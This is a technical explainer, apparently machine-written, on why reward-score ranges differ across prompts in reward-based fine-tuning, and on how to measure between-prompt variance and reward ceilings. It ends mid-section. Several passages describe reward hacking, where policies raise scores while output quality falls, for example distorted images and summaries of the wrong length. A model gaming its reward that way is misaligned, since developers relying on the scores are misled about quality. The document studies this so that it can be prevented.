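# How reward ranges differ between prompts, and why one global reward threshold misleads in training generative models

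## What a reward score means and why its range depends on the prompt

Many generative models go through reward-based fine-tuning late in their training. A developer takes a model that already writes text or draws images, called the policy, and adjusts it until its outputs earn higher scores from a second model, called the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and one output and returns a single number, which stands in for a human judgment of how good the output is. The best-known version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, so named because the reward model learns from people's choices between outputs.

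*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training loop. The policy receives a prompt from a dataset and generates one or more outputs, which the reward model scores. An optimizer then changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop runs for thousands or millions of batches. Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting policy. Image models can be trained with the same loop. Some developers use a more direct method and send the gradient of the score back through the image into the policy, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does.

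A reward model measures quality imperfectly, and training a policy to maximize its score tends to exploit its errors. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it should measure falls. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a reward model of human taste in pictures, and got over-saturated, unrealistic colours. Under every reward they tried, the pictures also had structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. They then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound image and one defective one, and HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 of them, barely better than chance. In text, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that summarization models wrote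 too little when trained for factual accuracy and too much when trained for summary quality.

Anyone who runs this loop eventually compares a score with a fixed number, which can serve as a target, a filter or an alarm. A target sets how high training should push the score or when training should stop. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), a comparison of training methods for image models, ran every method until its aesthetic score came close to 6.0, then compared the results on other measures. With a filter, the developer generates many outputs and trains only on those that score above the cut-off. With an alarm, a score beyond a set level counts as a sign that something has gone wrong. Lambert mentions a simple related check, which flags an answer if its estimated probability of being correct drops below a set level at any point in the text.

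A global threshold is a single reward cutoff applied to every prompt. It makes sense if a score of 0.7 means the same thing on every prompt, which the usual way of training reward models does not guarantee.

### Why the usual training loss leaves an offset free

Most reward models for language learn from pairs. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward, the formula becomes

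P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = e^r(x,y₁) / (e^r(x,y₁) + e^r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair, with y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one, is

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

Adding the same amount c(x), the prompt offset, to the score of every output for prompt x changes neither the loss nor the order of the outputs. The difference inside the brackets becomes (r(x,y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x,y⁻) + c(x)), and c(x) cancels. Since both members of a pair always share a prompt, c(x) can take a different value for every prompt without changing the loss. Infinitely many reward models therefore fit the same preferences equally well, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined.

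The offset does matter in filtering. Lambert illustrates filtering with invented rewards for four outputs for each of five prompts. The table below applies a cut-off of 0.7 to those rewards, then adds an offset of 0.3 to the fifth prompt's rewards only.

| Prompt | Original rewards | Outputs at or above 0.7 | Rewards after the offset | Outputs at or above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | same | 1 |
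| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 1 | same | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 2 | same | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 1 | same | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | 3 |

For prompt 5, the last output is still the best, and the probability that it beats the first is still σ(0.1), or about 0.52, but the number of accepted outputs rises from zero to three. A fixed quota does not help. The five highest scores in the original table include one output for prompt 1 and none for prompt 5, while after the offset they include none for prompt 1 and two for prompt 5. The outputs are identical in both cases, and a rater could not tell which set of scores is right by comparing outputs within a prompt.

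Reward models that learn from absolute ratings are in a different position. Suppose raters give each answer a mark, and training minimizes the squared error between reward and mark. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split this loss into two parts. With e for the error on one answer and ē for the average error over all answers to the prompt,

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē².

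The first part measures errors in the answers' scores relative to each other. The second is the squared gap between the prompt's average reward and its average mark, so it changes when the same offset is added to every answer's reward. If four answers have marks of 2, 3, 3 and 4 and the model reproduces them exactly, the loss is zero. Adding 0.5 to all four rewards raises the loss to 0.25, so training pushes them back down. Regression therefore recovers the raters' own scale, including any tendency to mark one kind of request more leniently than another.

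The offset can also be fixed without ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median or minimum score across several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They added a small penalty on the square of r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻), which pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. This fixes the scale only by convention, because the penalty pulls the midpoint of a pair towards zero whether both answers are excellent or both are useless.

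The mathematics allows arbitrary offsets between prompts, but trained networks may not have them. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested this on 4,000 prompts. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of five language models, then trained a linear predictor to guess the average reward from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. For one Bradley-Terry reward model, the predictor explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variation on prompts it had not seen, which it could not have done if the offsets were random. The researchers speculate that because preference datasets contain many prompts with few answers each, a network that has to generalize across prompts may learn a single scale. But predictability is weak evidence that the scale is fair, since a reward model that consistently gave lower scores on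 long prompts would be just as easy to predict.

### What an offset changes and what it leaves alone

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list how an offset affects common uses of a reward score. The same cancellation argument extends their list to other training steps. Centering subtracts a prompt's average reward from each of its scores. Group normalization also divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores of the outputs sampled for that prompt.

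| Operation | Effect of adding c(x) to all scores for a prompt |
|---|---|
| Comparing two outputs for the same prompt | None |
| Picking the best of several outputs for one prompt | None |
| Bradley-Terry training loss | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts with one reward model | None; the offset cancels |
| Centering and group normalization | None; the average moves by the same amount |
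| Ideal policy under raw reward and a KL penalty | None |
| Regression loss on absolute ratings | Changes the loss |
| Accepting outputs above a global threshold | Changes which outputs pass, and how good they are |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool drawn from many prompts | Changes which outputs stay |
| Average reward over a changing mix of prompts | Moves when the mix moves |
| Non-linear function of the raw reward | Changes the gaps between outputs, even within a prompt |
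| Median or minimum across reward models with different offsets | Can change which model's score counts |

Adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt does not change the ideal policy. With a KL penalty of strength γ, the policy that maximizes the objective gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/γ), where r is the output's reward. An offset multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every output to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Training in its simplest form can therefore tolerate offsets, though updates from small samples may get noisier. Offsets cause problems when training applies a nonlinear function to the reward or compares it with a constant.

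Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the effect of any non-linear transformation of a Bradley-Terry reward depends on the unknown offset. For example, the function log σ(r) flattens out at high rewards. If two outputs have rewards of 0 and 1, their transformed rewards differ by 0.38. Adding an offset of 3 to both rewards shrinks that difference to 0.03, which almost erases the preference between them. A global threshold is a cruder non-linear function, with one value below the line and another above it, so its result also depends on the offset. The paper instead defines a good output as one that beats a reference answer to the same prompt, and applies the function to the difference between the two rewards, which cancels the offset. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal.

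### Four reasons why prompts score differently

The arbitrary offset is only one reason a prompt's scores may be high or low. It carries no information about quality, so we would lose nothing by removing it if we could remove it alone.

The reward model may also be biased towards some kinds of prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided 356 single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers, at the median prompt length. All 17 released reward models they tested gave lower average scores on the longer half, and for 15 of them the difference was larger than sampling error would explain. Human ratings of helpfulness showed no clear difference. A bias like this can be more harmful than a pure offset, because a reward model processes the prompt and output as one text and does not cleanly separate them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias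 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that if all the training answers to essay requests look like essays, part of the bias becomes attached to the essay format and also affects the scores of essays written for other kinds of request. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an actual advertisement at −3.15. A reward model trained with their correction, which estimates the average reward for each prompt and subtracts it, put the advertisement first. This is a single example, but the ordinary model ranked two outputs for the same prompt in the wrong order, which a pure offset cannot cause.

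The reward range also depends on what the prompt allows. "A red apple on a white table" is easy to satisfy completely. A market square with twelve stalls, each with its own goods and a legible sign, leaves far more to go wrong, and even a good picture of it may match the request less exactly. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest rewards differed from prompt to prompt. They attribute this to what the prompts permit. They may well be right, but a reward model that systematically scores crowded scenes lower would produce the same pattern. Evidence that doesn't rely on a reward model avoids this ambiguity. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six answers to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. All six answers complied for 218 prompts, and none did for 54.

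Those figures also reflect how well the policy handles the prompt. A request that one model handles easily may be too hard for another. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sent each prompt to whichever of their five language models had the highest predicted reward for it, which worked better than sending every prompt to any single model. The prompt's offset is the same for every model, so it cannot explain that gain, but part of the gain could still come from the reward model scoring one model's style higher.

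An average reward for a prompt therefore mixes an arbitrary offset, a bias, the difficulty of the request and the skill of the policy. If one prompt averages 0.4 and another 0.7, we cannot tell from the scores alone which of these is responsible. Ratings on a common scale can show whether people also find the answers to the first prompt worse, and running a second policy on the same prompt can show whether a better answer was possible. The distinction matters because a filter should often respond to difficulty and skill. Human raters of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, gave some prompts' answers higher marks than others', and when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt averages from reward scores, the answers that survived filtering were worse by those marks. The policy's skill should also change during training, while the offset of a fixed reward model does not.

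### Average, spread and ceiling

Prompts can differ in their average score, in how widely their scores vary, and in the highest score an acceptable output can reach. Each of these differences makes a global threshold fail in a different way.

The simplest difference between prompts is in their average reward. If outputs for one prompt cluster around 0.8 and outputs for another around 0.5, a cut-off of 0.7 passes nearly everything for the first and nearly nothing for the second, so it selects prompts even if its user didn't intend that. An offset produces this pattern because it shifts the average and the maximum equally without changing the spread.

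A single reward threshold can mislead even when two prompts have the same average reward, because their spreads can differ. For example, rewards for two prompts might both follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5, but with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2. About 31 percent of outputs for the prompt with the wider spread would exceed 0.6, compared with fewer than one in a million for the other. Centering the rewards by subtracting each prompt's average wouldn't remove this difference, because the averages are already equal. Narrow spreads are common in image training. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give very similar scores to different images for the same prompt. Dividing by the spread puts such prompts on a common scale, but it can magnify meaningless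 differences.

The reward ceiling is the highest reward that an acceptable output for a given prompt can earn. It is the hardest of the three to see, because a weak policy may score similarly on two prompts even when the ceiling is much higher on one. Say the ceiling is 0.9 for the apple and 0.6 for the market square. If the target is 0.8, the policy can reach it on the apple by drawing a better apple, but on the market square it can do so only by reward hacking, that is, by producing an unacceptable picture that still scores 0.8. Ba and colleagues argue that a shared target causes reward hacking on some prompts.

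A single threshold also fails as an alarm for reward hacking. If it is set at 0.95, safely above any score an apple image can reach without reward hacking, it misses a hacked image of a market square that scores 0.8. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that image would also flag the best legitimate apple images.

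## Measuring how much rewards differ between prompts

A global threshold does little harm if all prompts have nearly the same range of rewards, but the harm becomes large when the ranges barely overlap. How much the ranges differ depends on the reward model, the policy and the prompts, so a developer has to measure it. The developer can do this before training starts, using only sampled outputs and their scores.

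### Collecting the scores

The prompts used for the measurement should come from the same sources as the training prompts, in the same proportions, because the result depends heavily on the mix. The usual measure is the between-prompt share, the fraction of the variance in reward scores that lies between prompts rather than among outputs for the same prompt. For Tulu-3, one of the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, the share was 0.64 across all 519 validation prompts in HelpSteer2, but only 0.45 across the 356 prompts with a single message. A developer who measured the share on single messages and then trained on longer conversations would underestimate the share in training.

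The next step is to sample n outputs for each prompt from one fixed model, normally the policy before training, with the sampling settings that training will use. Mixing outputs from several models would add the differences between those models to the spread within each prompt. More samples reduce only some kinds of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), a study of scores that language models assign, separates random variation between items and between repeated runs, which shrinks with averaging, from the effect of having chosen one model, temperature or scoring method, which does not. The paper therefore recommends reporting how the result changes under other choices.

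For each prompt, the developer then reports the mean reward, the standard deviation and an upper quantile, such as the 90th percentile. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of outputs, so with 16 outputs it is about a quarter of the standard deviation. Upper quantiles need more outputs to estimate reliably. With 20 outputs, only two scores lie above the 90th percentile, so one image with an unusually high score can change the estimate noticeably.

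### Splitting the variance

Per-prompt figures for thousands of prompts are hard to read, and the between-prompt share condenses them into one number. Suppose the reward for output j of prompt i is

r_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij,

where μ is the overall average, a_i is the amount by which prompt i's true average differs from it, and e_ij is the remaining variation from one output to the next. If the a_i have variance σ_a² and the e_ij have variance σ_e², the total variance is σ_a² + σ_e², and the share is

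S = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²).

Statisticians call this ratio an intraclass correlation because it equals the correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen outputs for the same prompt. When S is 0, knowing the prompt doesn't help predict its average score, and when S is close to 1, the prompt almost determines the score.

Translating a share into pass rates makes it easier to interpret. Suppose that all the variation follows bell curves and a global threshold keeps the top 30 percent of outputs. With a share of 0.5, the threshold keeps about 60 percent of the outputs for a prompt whose average is one standard deviation above the typical prompt's, and 4 percent for a prompt one standard deviation below. With a share of 0.26, the figures are 49 and 11 percent. With a share of zero and equal spreads, the threshold keeps 30 percent of the outputs for every prompt.

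Estimating S from a few outputs per prompt requires a correction. Let W be the average of the prompts' sample variances, and V the variance of their sample means. V is too large as an estimate of σ_a², because each sample mean contains luck. The mean of n outputs has a sampling variance of σ_e²/n, so V is on average σ_a² + σ_e²/n. Subtracting the estimated luck gives

B = V − W/n, and S = B / (B + W).

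Without the correction, prompts seem to differ even when their true average rewards are all equal. In that case, V / (V + W) is about 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33 with two outputs per prompt, 0.20 with four and 0.02 with fifty. The corrected estimate instead averages around zero and can be slightly negative.

The following invented scores show the calculation for three prompts with four outputs each.

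| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Sample variance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.0067 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.0267 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.0067 | 0.5 |

The average sample variance W is 0.0133, and the variance of the three means V is 0.0100. Subtracting the correction W/4, which is 0.0033, from V gives a B of 0.0067. The share S is then 0.0067 / 0.0200, or 0.33. Without the correction, it would be 0.43. Prompts A and B have different means but the same highest score, because prompt B's scores vary more. S doesn't show this difference in spread because W is an average over all the prompts, which is one reason to report the per-prompt figures as well.

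The estimate also needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get one. Each of a few thousand repetitions draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the outputs for each drawn prompt, and recomputes the share. Drawing individual outputs instead would treat scores for the same prompt as independent and make the interval too narrow.

When the total number of outputs is fixed, it is usually better to sample more prompts than more outputs per prompt. If the true share of reward variance between prompts is 0.5, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.08 for 20 prompts with 50 outputs each, and about 0.03 for 250 prompts with four outputs each. Estimating the upper quantiles of a prompt's rewards takes more outputs per prompt, because four outputs give almost no information about the top of its range. A developer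 who needs both estimates can score a few outputs on many prompts and more outputs on a random subset of them.

### Image rewards

In their 20-prompt comparison, Ba and colleagues scored images from Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo with ICT, a reward model that measures how well an image matches its prompt. They also plotted scores from HP, an unrelated reward model of human preference. The ranges differed between prompts under both models, but 20 prompts are too few to show how common large differences are.

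They also published exact figures for three prompts, based on 50 images per prompt at training step 300. The table below gives each mean with its standard deviation in brackets. The last column is calculated from these rounded figures using the formula above.

| Reward model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Between-prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (match to prompt) | 0.2205 (0.03) | 0.1421 (0.04) | 0.2956 (0.03) | 0.84 |
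| ICT (match to prompt) | 0.8676 (0.09) | 0.8114 (0.09) | 0.9095 (0.06) | 0.26 |
| HPS (human preference) | 0.2449 (0.007) | 0.2661 (0.01) | 0.2749 (0.007) | 0.78 |
| HP (human preference) | 0.7800 (0.0006) | 0.7805 (0.0009) | 0.7805 (0.0005) | 0.14 |

CLIP scores show the most striking difference, with means for prompts 2 and 3 that are 0.15 apart, around four times the standard deviation within either prompt. If the scores follow bell curves, a global threshold of 0.22 would pass about half the images for prompt 1, 3 percent for prompt 2 and 99 percent for prompt 3. The high shares for CLIP and HPS fit the narrow spreads reported in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, since any gap between prompts is larger relative to a small spread within them.

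Which prompt has the lowest mean reward also depends on the reward model. Prompt 2 has the lowest mean under CLIP and ICT, while prompt 1 has the lowest under HPS. A low mean therefore cannot simply indicate that a prompt is hard in general, and a developer who combines several rewards has to measure each one separately.

The shares are very uncertain because the table covers only three prompts. If prompt averages follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for ICT runs from about 0.07 to 0.94. All the images also came from one base model. Ba and colleagues state that reward hacking had already occurred by step 300, so the figures describe a damaged policy. In a separate table that follows one prompt through training, the average CLIP score fell from 0.2879 at step 100 to 0.2200 at step 300, a drop about as large as the gap between prompts 1 and 3. Some of the differences between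 the three prompts may exist because hacking had gone further on some than on others. A baseline for setting thresholds should use images from before training.

In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several untuned image generators and scored them with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Both the mean score and the standard deviation varied greatly from prompt to prompt. They conclude that the prompt influences the range of achievable scores more than the generator does. This study is better evidence than the three-prompt table that large differences are normal, because it used more prompts, several generators and no reward training.

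Some prompts scored high or low with most generators, but the correlations between generators' prompt averages were far from perfect. A prompt offset cannot explain these differences, which probably come from what each generator can draw and from the noise in averages of 20 images. Per-prompt figures measured on one generator are therefore a poor substitute for figures measured on the policy that will be trained.

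Kim and colleagues started every prompt from the same random seed, so the first image for each prompt came from the same initial noise. If some noise patterns produced good images whatever the prompt, scores for different prompts would rise and fall together, and the simple decomposition would be wrong. They checked for this and found that, in the generator they tested, a noise pattern whose image scored well on one prompt was hardly more likely to produce a high-scoring image on another. Reusing seeds across prompts therefore seems safe, at least for that generator.

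The spread of rewards within prompts is no more stable than the averages. *HPSv3++* (2026) presents an image reward model that also takes as inputs how capable the generator is and how far reinforcement learning has progressed. With the progress input at zero, the average standard deviation within a group of images was 0.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1.24 for SDXL and 0.99 for Qwen-Image. Raising the progress input to its maximum, with the images unchanged, increased these figures to 1.05, 1.60 and 1.21. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this roughly doubled the variance within groups. If prompt averages had stayed equally far apart, a between-prompt share of total variance of 0.5 would have fallen to about 0.32. Measurements with this type of reward model should therefore use the same settings as training.

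None of these image studies includes human ratings on a scale shared by all prompts, so they show that scores differ between prompts but not whether image quality differs as much.

### Text rewards and the human comparison

Even a perfect reward model would give lower average scores to prompts whose answers are worse, so a high share is not in itself a fault. To judge whether a reward model's share is too high, we need to know how much human ratings of the same answers vary between prompts.

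Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made this comparison on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer. HelpSteer2's validation set has two answers per prompt, and each rating is the average of several raters' scores. In HelpSteer, they used 378 validation prompts with four answers each and one rater per answer. The table gives the shares for people and for the study's six main reward models. It also includes a test in which one fixed instruction replaced every prompt.

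| Scorer | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, fixed instruction | HelpSteer | HelpSteer, fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | −0.01 | n/a | 0.26 | n/a |
| URM | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| ArmoRM | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| DPA | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

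On HelpSteer2, the six models have shares of 0.34 to 0.64, against about zero for people. On HelpSteer, eighteen publicly released scorers, some of them ordinary language models acting as judges, have shares of 0.45 to 0.65, against 0.26 for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two commercial models that rated the same answers, have shares of 0.60 and 0.55. Scorers built in different ways therefore show higher shares than people. A reward model's share also depends on the dataset, since URM has the lowest of the six on HelpSteer2 but DPA has the lowest on HelpSteer.

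Rater noise accounts for some of the gap between the models' shares and the human share. When a rater marks an answer too high or too low by chance, the error adds variance among answers to the same prompt, which lowers the human share. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the human share by the reliability of the ratings, the fraction of their variance that does not come from rater noise. HelpSteer has only one rating per answer, so they used reliability estimates from HelpSteer2, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. The corrected human share on HelpSteer is between 0.32 and 0.55. The upper end of that range overlaps with the models' shares, so most of the gap on HelpSteer could be due to rater noise.

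On HelpSteer2 the same correction changes nothing, because a share of zero stays at zero at any reliability. That zero may be too low, though, because raters marked the two answers to a prompt one after the other and may have rated the second by comparison with the first, which would hide real differences between prompts. In the much larger training set, the ratings of the two answers even have a slightly negative correlation (−0.08). HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 also differ in where the answers came from and who rated them, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. The HelpSteer2 comparison probably overstates the excess, and the HelpSteer comparison does not determine its size.

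The human share must also come from ratings of the same quality that the reward model is supposed to measure. In HelpSteer2's training set, the share is 0.02 for human ratings of helpfulness but 0.64 for ratings of complexity. This makes sense, because any competent writer gives a complex answer to a question about tax law. A share of 0.6 would therefore match the raters well in a reward model of complexity, but not in one of helpfulness.

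A reward model and the raters could have equal shares and still favour different prompts. A direct check is to correlate each prompt's average model score with its average human rating. On HelpSteer, this gives 0.40 to 0.58 for the six models. These figures overstate agreement about prompts because both averages come from the same answers, so they also reflect agreement about individual answers. Taking the model's average from one half of each prompt's answers and the human average from the other half reduces the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.31. That is still reasonable, since human ratings of the two halves correlate at only 0.38. On HelpSteer2, the same split gives correlations within 0.08 of zero.

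So the scorers' results on HelpSteer partly reflect real differences in how good the answers are, while the ratings on HelpSteer2 do not support the differences between prompt averages.

### Where the differences come from

The fixed-instruction test checks whether scores cluster by prompt because the reward model reads the prompt. The researchers rescored every answer after replacing the original prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." If the clustering came only from the prompt's text, it should have dropped sharply. It mostly stayed about the same, and in several cases it increased.

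Rewards probably still cluster by prompt when the prompt is removed because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. For example, answers to a programming question contain code, and answers to a request for a poem have short lines. A reward model that favors code will give similar scores to all the programming answers, even without the question in its input.

Using the fixed instruction does change which prompts score high. For Skywork V2 on HelpSteer, the share was 0.56 with the real prompts and 0.61 with the fixed instruction, but the two sets of prompt averages had a correlation of only 0.11. Across the six models, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The reward models needed the real prompts to agree with people about which prompts had better answers, and the share did not reflect the loss of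 agreement. However, an answer paired with "Please respond." is an unusual input, and reward models may behave oddly on it.

A complementary test keeps the prompts but replaces every answer with the same polite sentence, which thanks the user and promises to help. Any differences in score must come from the prompt. On HelpSteer2, the correlation between these scores and the prompts' usual averages ranged from −0.30 for DPA to 0.40 for Tulu-3. So for most of the models, the prompt's text alone determines only a modest part of its usual average. The test takes little compute because it needs only one score per prompt and no sampling.

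As noted earlier, reward models consistently score answers to longer prompts lower, but the effect is limited. On single-message prompts, the drop was 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, depending on the model. Human ratings dropped by 0.05, well within sampling error, and the drop was clearly larger than this for 10 of the 17 models. Including conversations with several turns, which make up much of the longer half of the prompts, increased the models' drop to between 0.21 and 0.73.

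Here too, the prompt's text does not always cause the difference. Replacing the prompt with the fixed instruction widened ArmoRM's gap between long and short prompts from 0.33 to 0.53 standard deviations, so that gap must come from the answers given to long prompts. The same change shrank the Llama-based Skywork model's gap from 0.17 to 0.03. Prompt length and the number of turns together explained between 1 and 24 percent of the variance in prompt averages on HelpSteer2. Adjusting thresholds for length alone would therefore leave most of the differences between prompts, although a fuller description of the prompt can predict its average somewhat better.

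### What the share leaves out

Adding a prompt offset can move the share to almost any value. If a prompt's offset is c, the new share is

S′ = (σ_a² + σ_c² + 2 cov(a, c)) / (σ_a² + σ_c² + 2 cov(a, c) + σ_e²),

where σ_c² is the variance of the offsets and cov(a, c) is their covariance with the prompts' original averages. In the invented example above, adding 0.2 to all of prompt C's scores lowers the share from 0.33 to zero, and subtracting 0.2 raises it to 0.75.

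Bradley-Terry training leaves the offsets free, so the share can vary between training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same preference pairs five times with different random seeds. The shares on HelpSteer2 ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 with the Bradley-Terry loss, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 with regression on the ratings, which penalizes wrong offsets.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, found a related instability in the scores themselves. They trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, then compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance across the ten models averaged 4.71 for the score of a single answer, but only 0.09 for the difference between two answers to the same prompt. If the models' errors on the two answers had been independent, the variance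 of the difference would have been about twice that of a single score. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from shifts that affected both answers equally. On ordinary chat prompts the two variances were closer, at 4.22 for a single score and 2.37 for the difference. Some of the shift may be a constant that raises all of a model's scores equally, which would not affect the share but would still make a threshold carried over from another model wrong. Either way, a developer who retrains a reward model should repeat the whole measurement, even if the data and settings have not changed.

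Rescaling the scores can also change the share. Any strictly increasing function preserves the order of all outputs across all prompts, so a filter that keeps the top 30 percent still keeps the same outputs. But a nonlinear function changes the variances, because it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge on a scale from 1 to 5, and its median score was 4.89, so half of its scores fell between 4.89 and 5. Replacing each score with its rank raised its share from 0.32 to 0.46. The same change raised ArmoRM's share from 0.51 to 0.61 and left Tulu-3's at 0.64.

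A difference of 0.1 between two reward models' shares may thus reflect only the shape of their scales. Reporting the share computed on ranks as well guards against this, because an increasing function doesn't change ranks. The main finding on HelpSteer2 also holds for ranks, where the seventeen scorers' shares range from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with −0.10 for the human ratings.

A lower share does not make a reward model better at choosing outputs. Of the six models tested on HelpSteer, the two with the lowest shares, DPA and ArmoRM, did select the most helpful answers when the researchers kept the top 30 percent. But centering, which would bring any model's share down to about zero, made the selected answers worse for all six. A developer choosing between reward models for a filter needs to compare the quality of the outputs each one keeps.

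## Estimating the highest reward a prompt can honestly earn

The mean and spread of a prompt's rewards describe what a policy usually produces. Setting a target or an alarm also requires an estimate of the top of the range, the reward ceiling. Ba and colleagues define it formally. Let F be the set of images that people would find acceptable for a prompt, and R(x) the reward of image x. The ceiling is

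sup R(x) over all x in F,

where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no reward in the set exceeds. They count an image as hacked if its reward is above this ceiling and people judge it worse than every image in F.

The definition of the ceiling doesn't involve the policy, so an acceptable picture from any source counts. But the ceiling does depend on who judges the pictures. A stricter judge accepts fewer of them, which can lower the ceiling but never raise it.

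Nobody can list every acceptable image for a prompt, so developers estimate the highest reward those images could earn by taking the maximum among M sampled outputs. Ba and colleagues use M = 50 and call the result a "sufficiently tight" approximation, but they do not report how the estimate changes with M.

### How the observed maximum behaves

If a prompt's rewards follow a bell curve, the expected maximum of n samples depends only on the mean, the standard deviation and n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives it as about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. The table shows this value and how much the maximum varies between sets of n samples, both in standard deviations of the prompt's rewards.

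| Samples | Expected maximum above the mean | Standard deviation of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 |

The expected maximum grows without limit as the number of samples n increases. For large n it approaches √(2 ln n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates. The observed maximum therefore depends partly on how many samples the developer drew. If one prompt gets 10 samples and an identical one gets 1,000, the second prompt's estimated ceiling will be 1.7 standard deviations higher on average.

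Using equal sample sizes removes that bias, but the observed maxima still vary by chance. If rewards for 20 prompts all followed the same bell curve and each prompt had 50 samples, the highest and lowest observed maxima would still typically differ by about 1.7 standard deviations. So some of the variation in highest rewards that Ba and colleagues found across 20 prompts is probably due to chance.

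Real rewards show the same growth. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, generated 128 images for each of 800 prompts from GenEval2, a benchmark whose prompts combine several objects, attributes and relations. A vision-language model scored each image between 0 and 1. For Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium before any reward training, the highest score per prompt averaged 0.50 with 16 images, 0.57 with 32, 0.63 with 64 and 0.685 with 128. Going from 64 to 128 images still added 0.055, so the best score from 50 images would not have been close to a ceiling.

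Wang and Ying calculated the figures for smaller samples by averaging the maximum over every possible subset of that size from the 128 images. The same method lets us compare prompts with different numbers of samples. For example, the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 form six possible pairs, with maxima of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, so the expected best of two is 0.6.

### Steadier estimates

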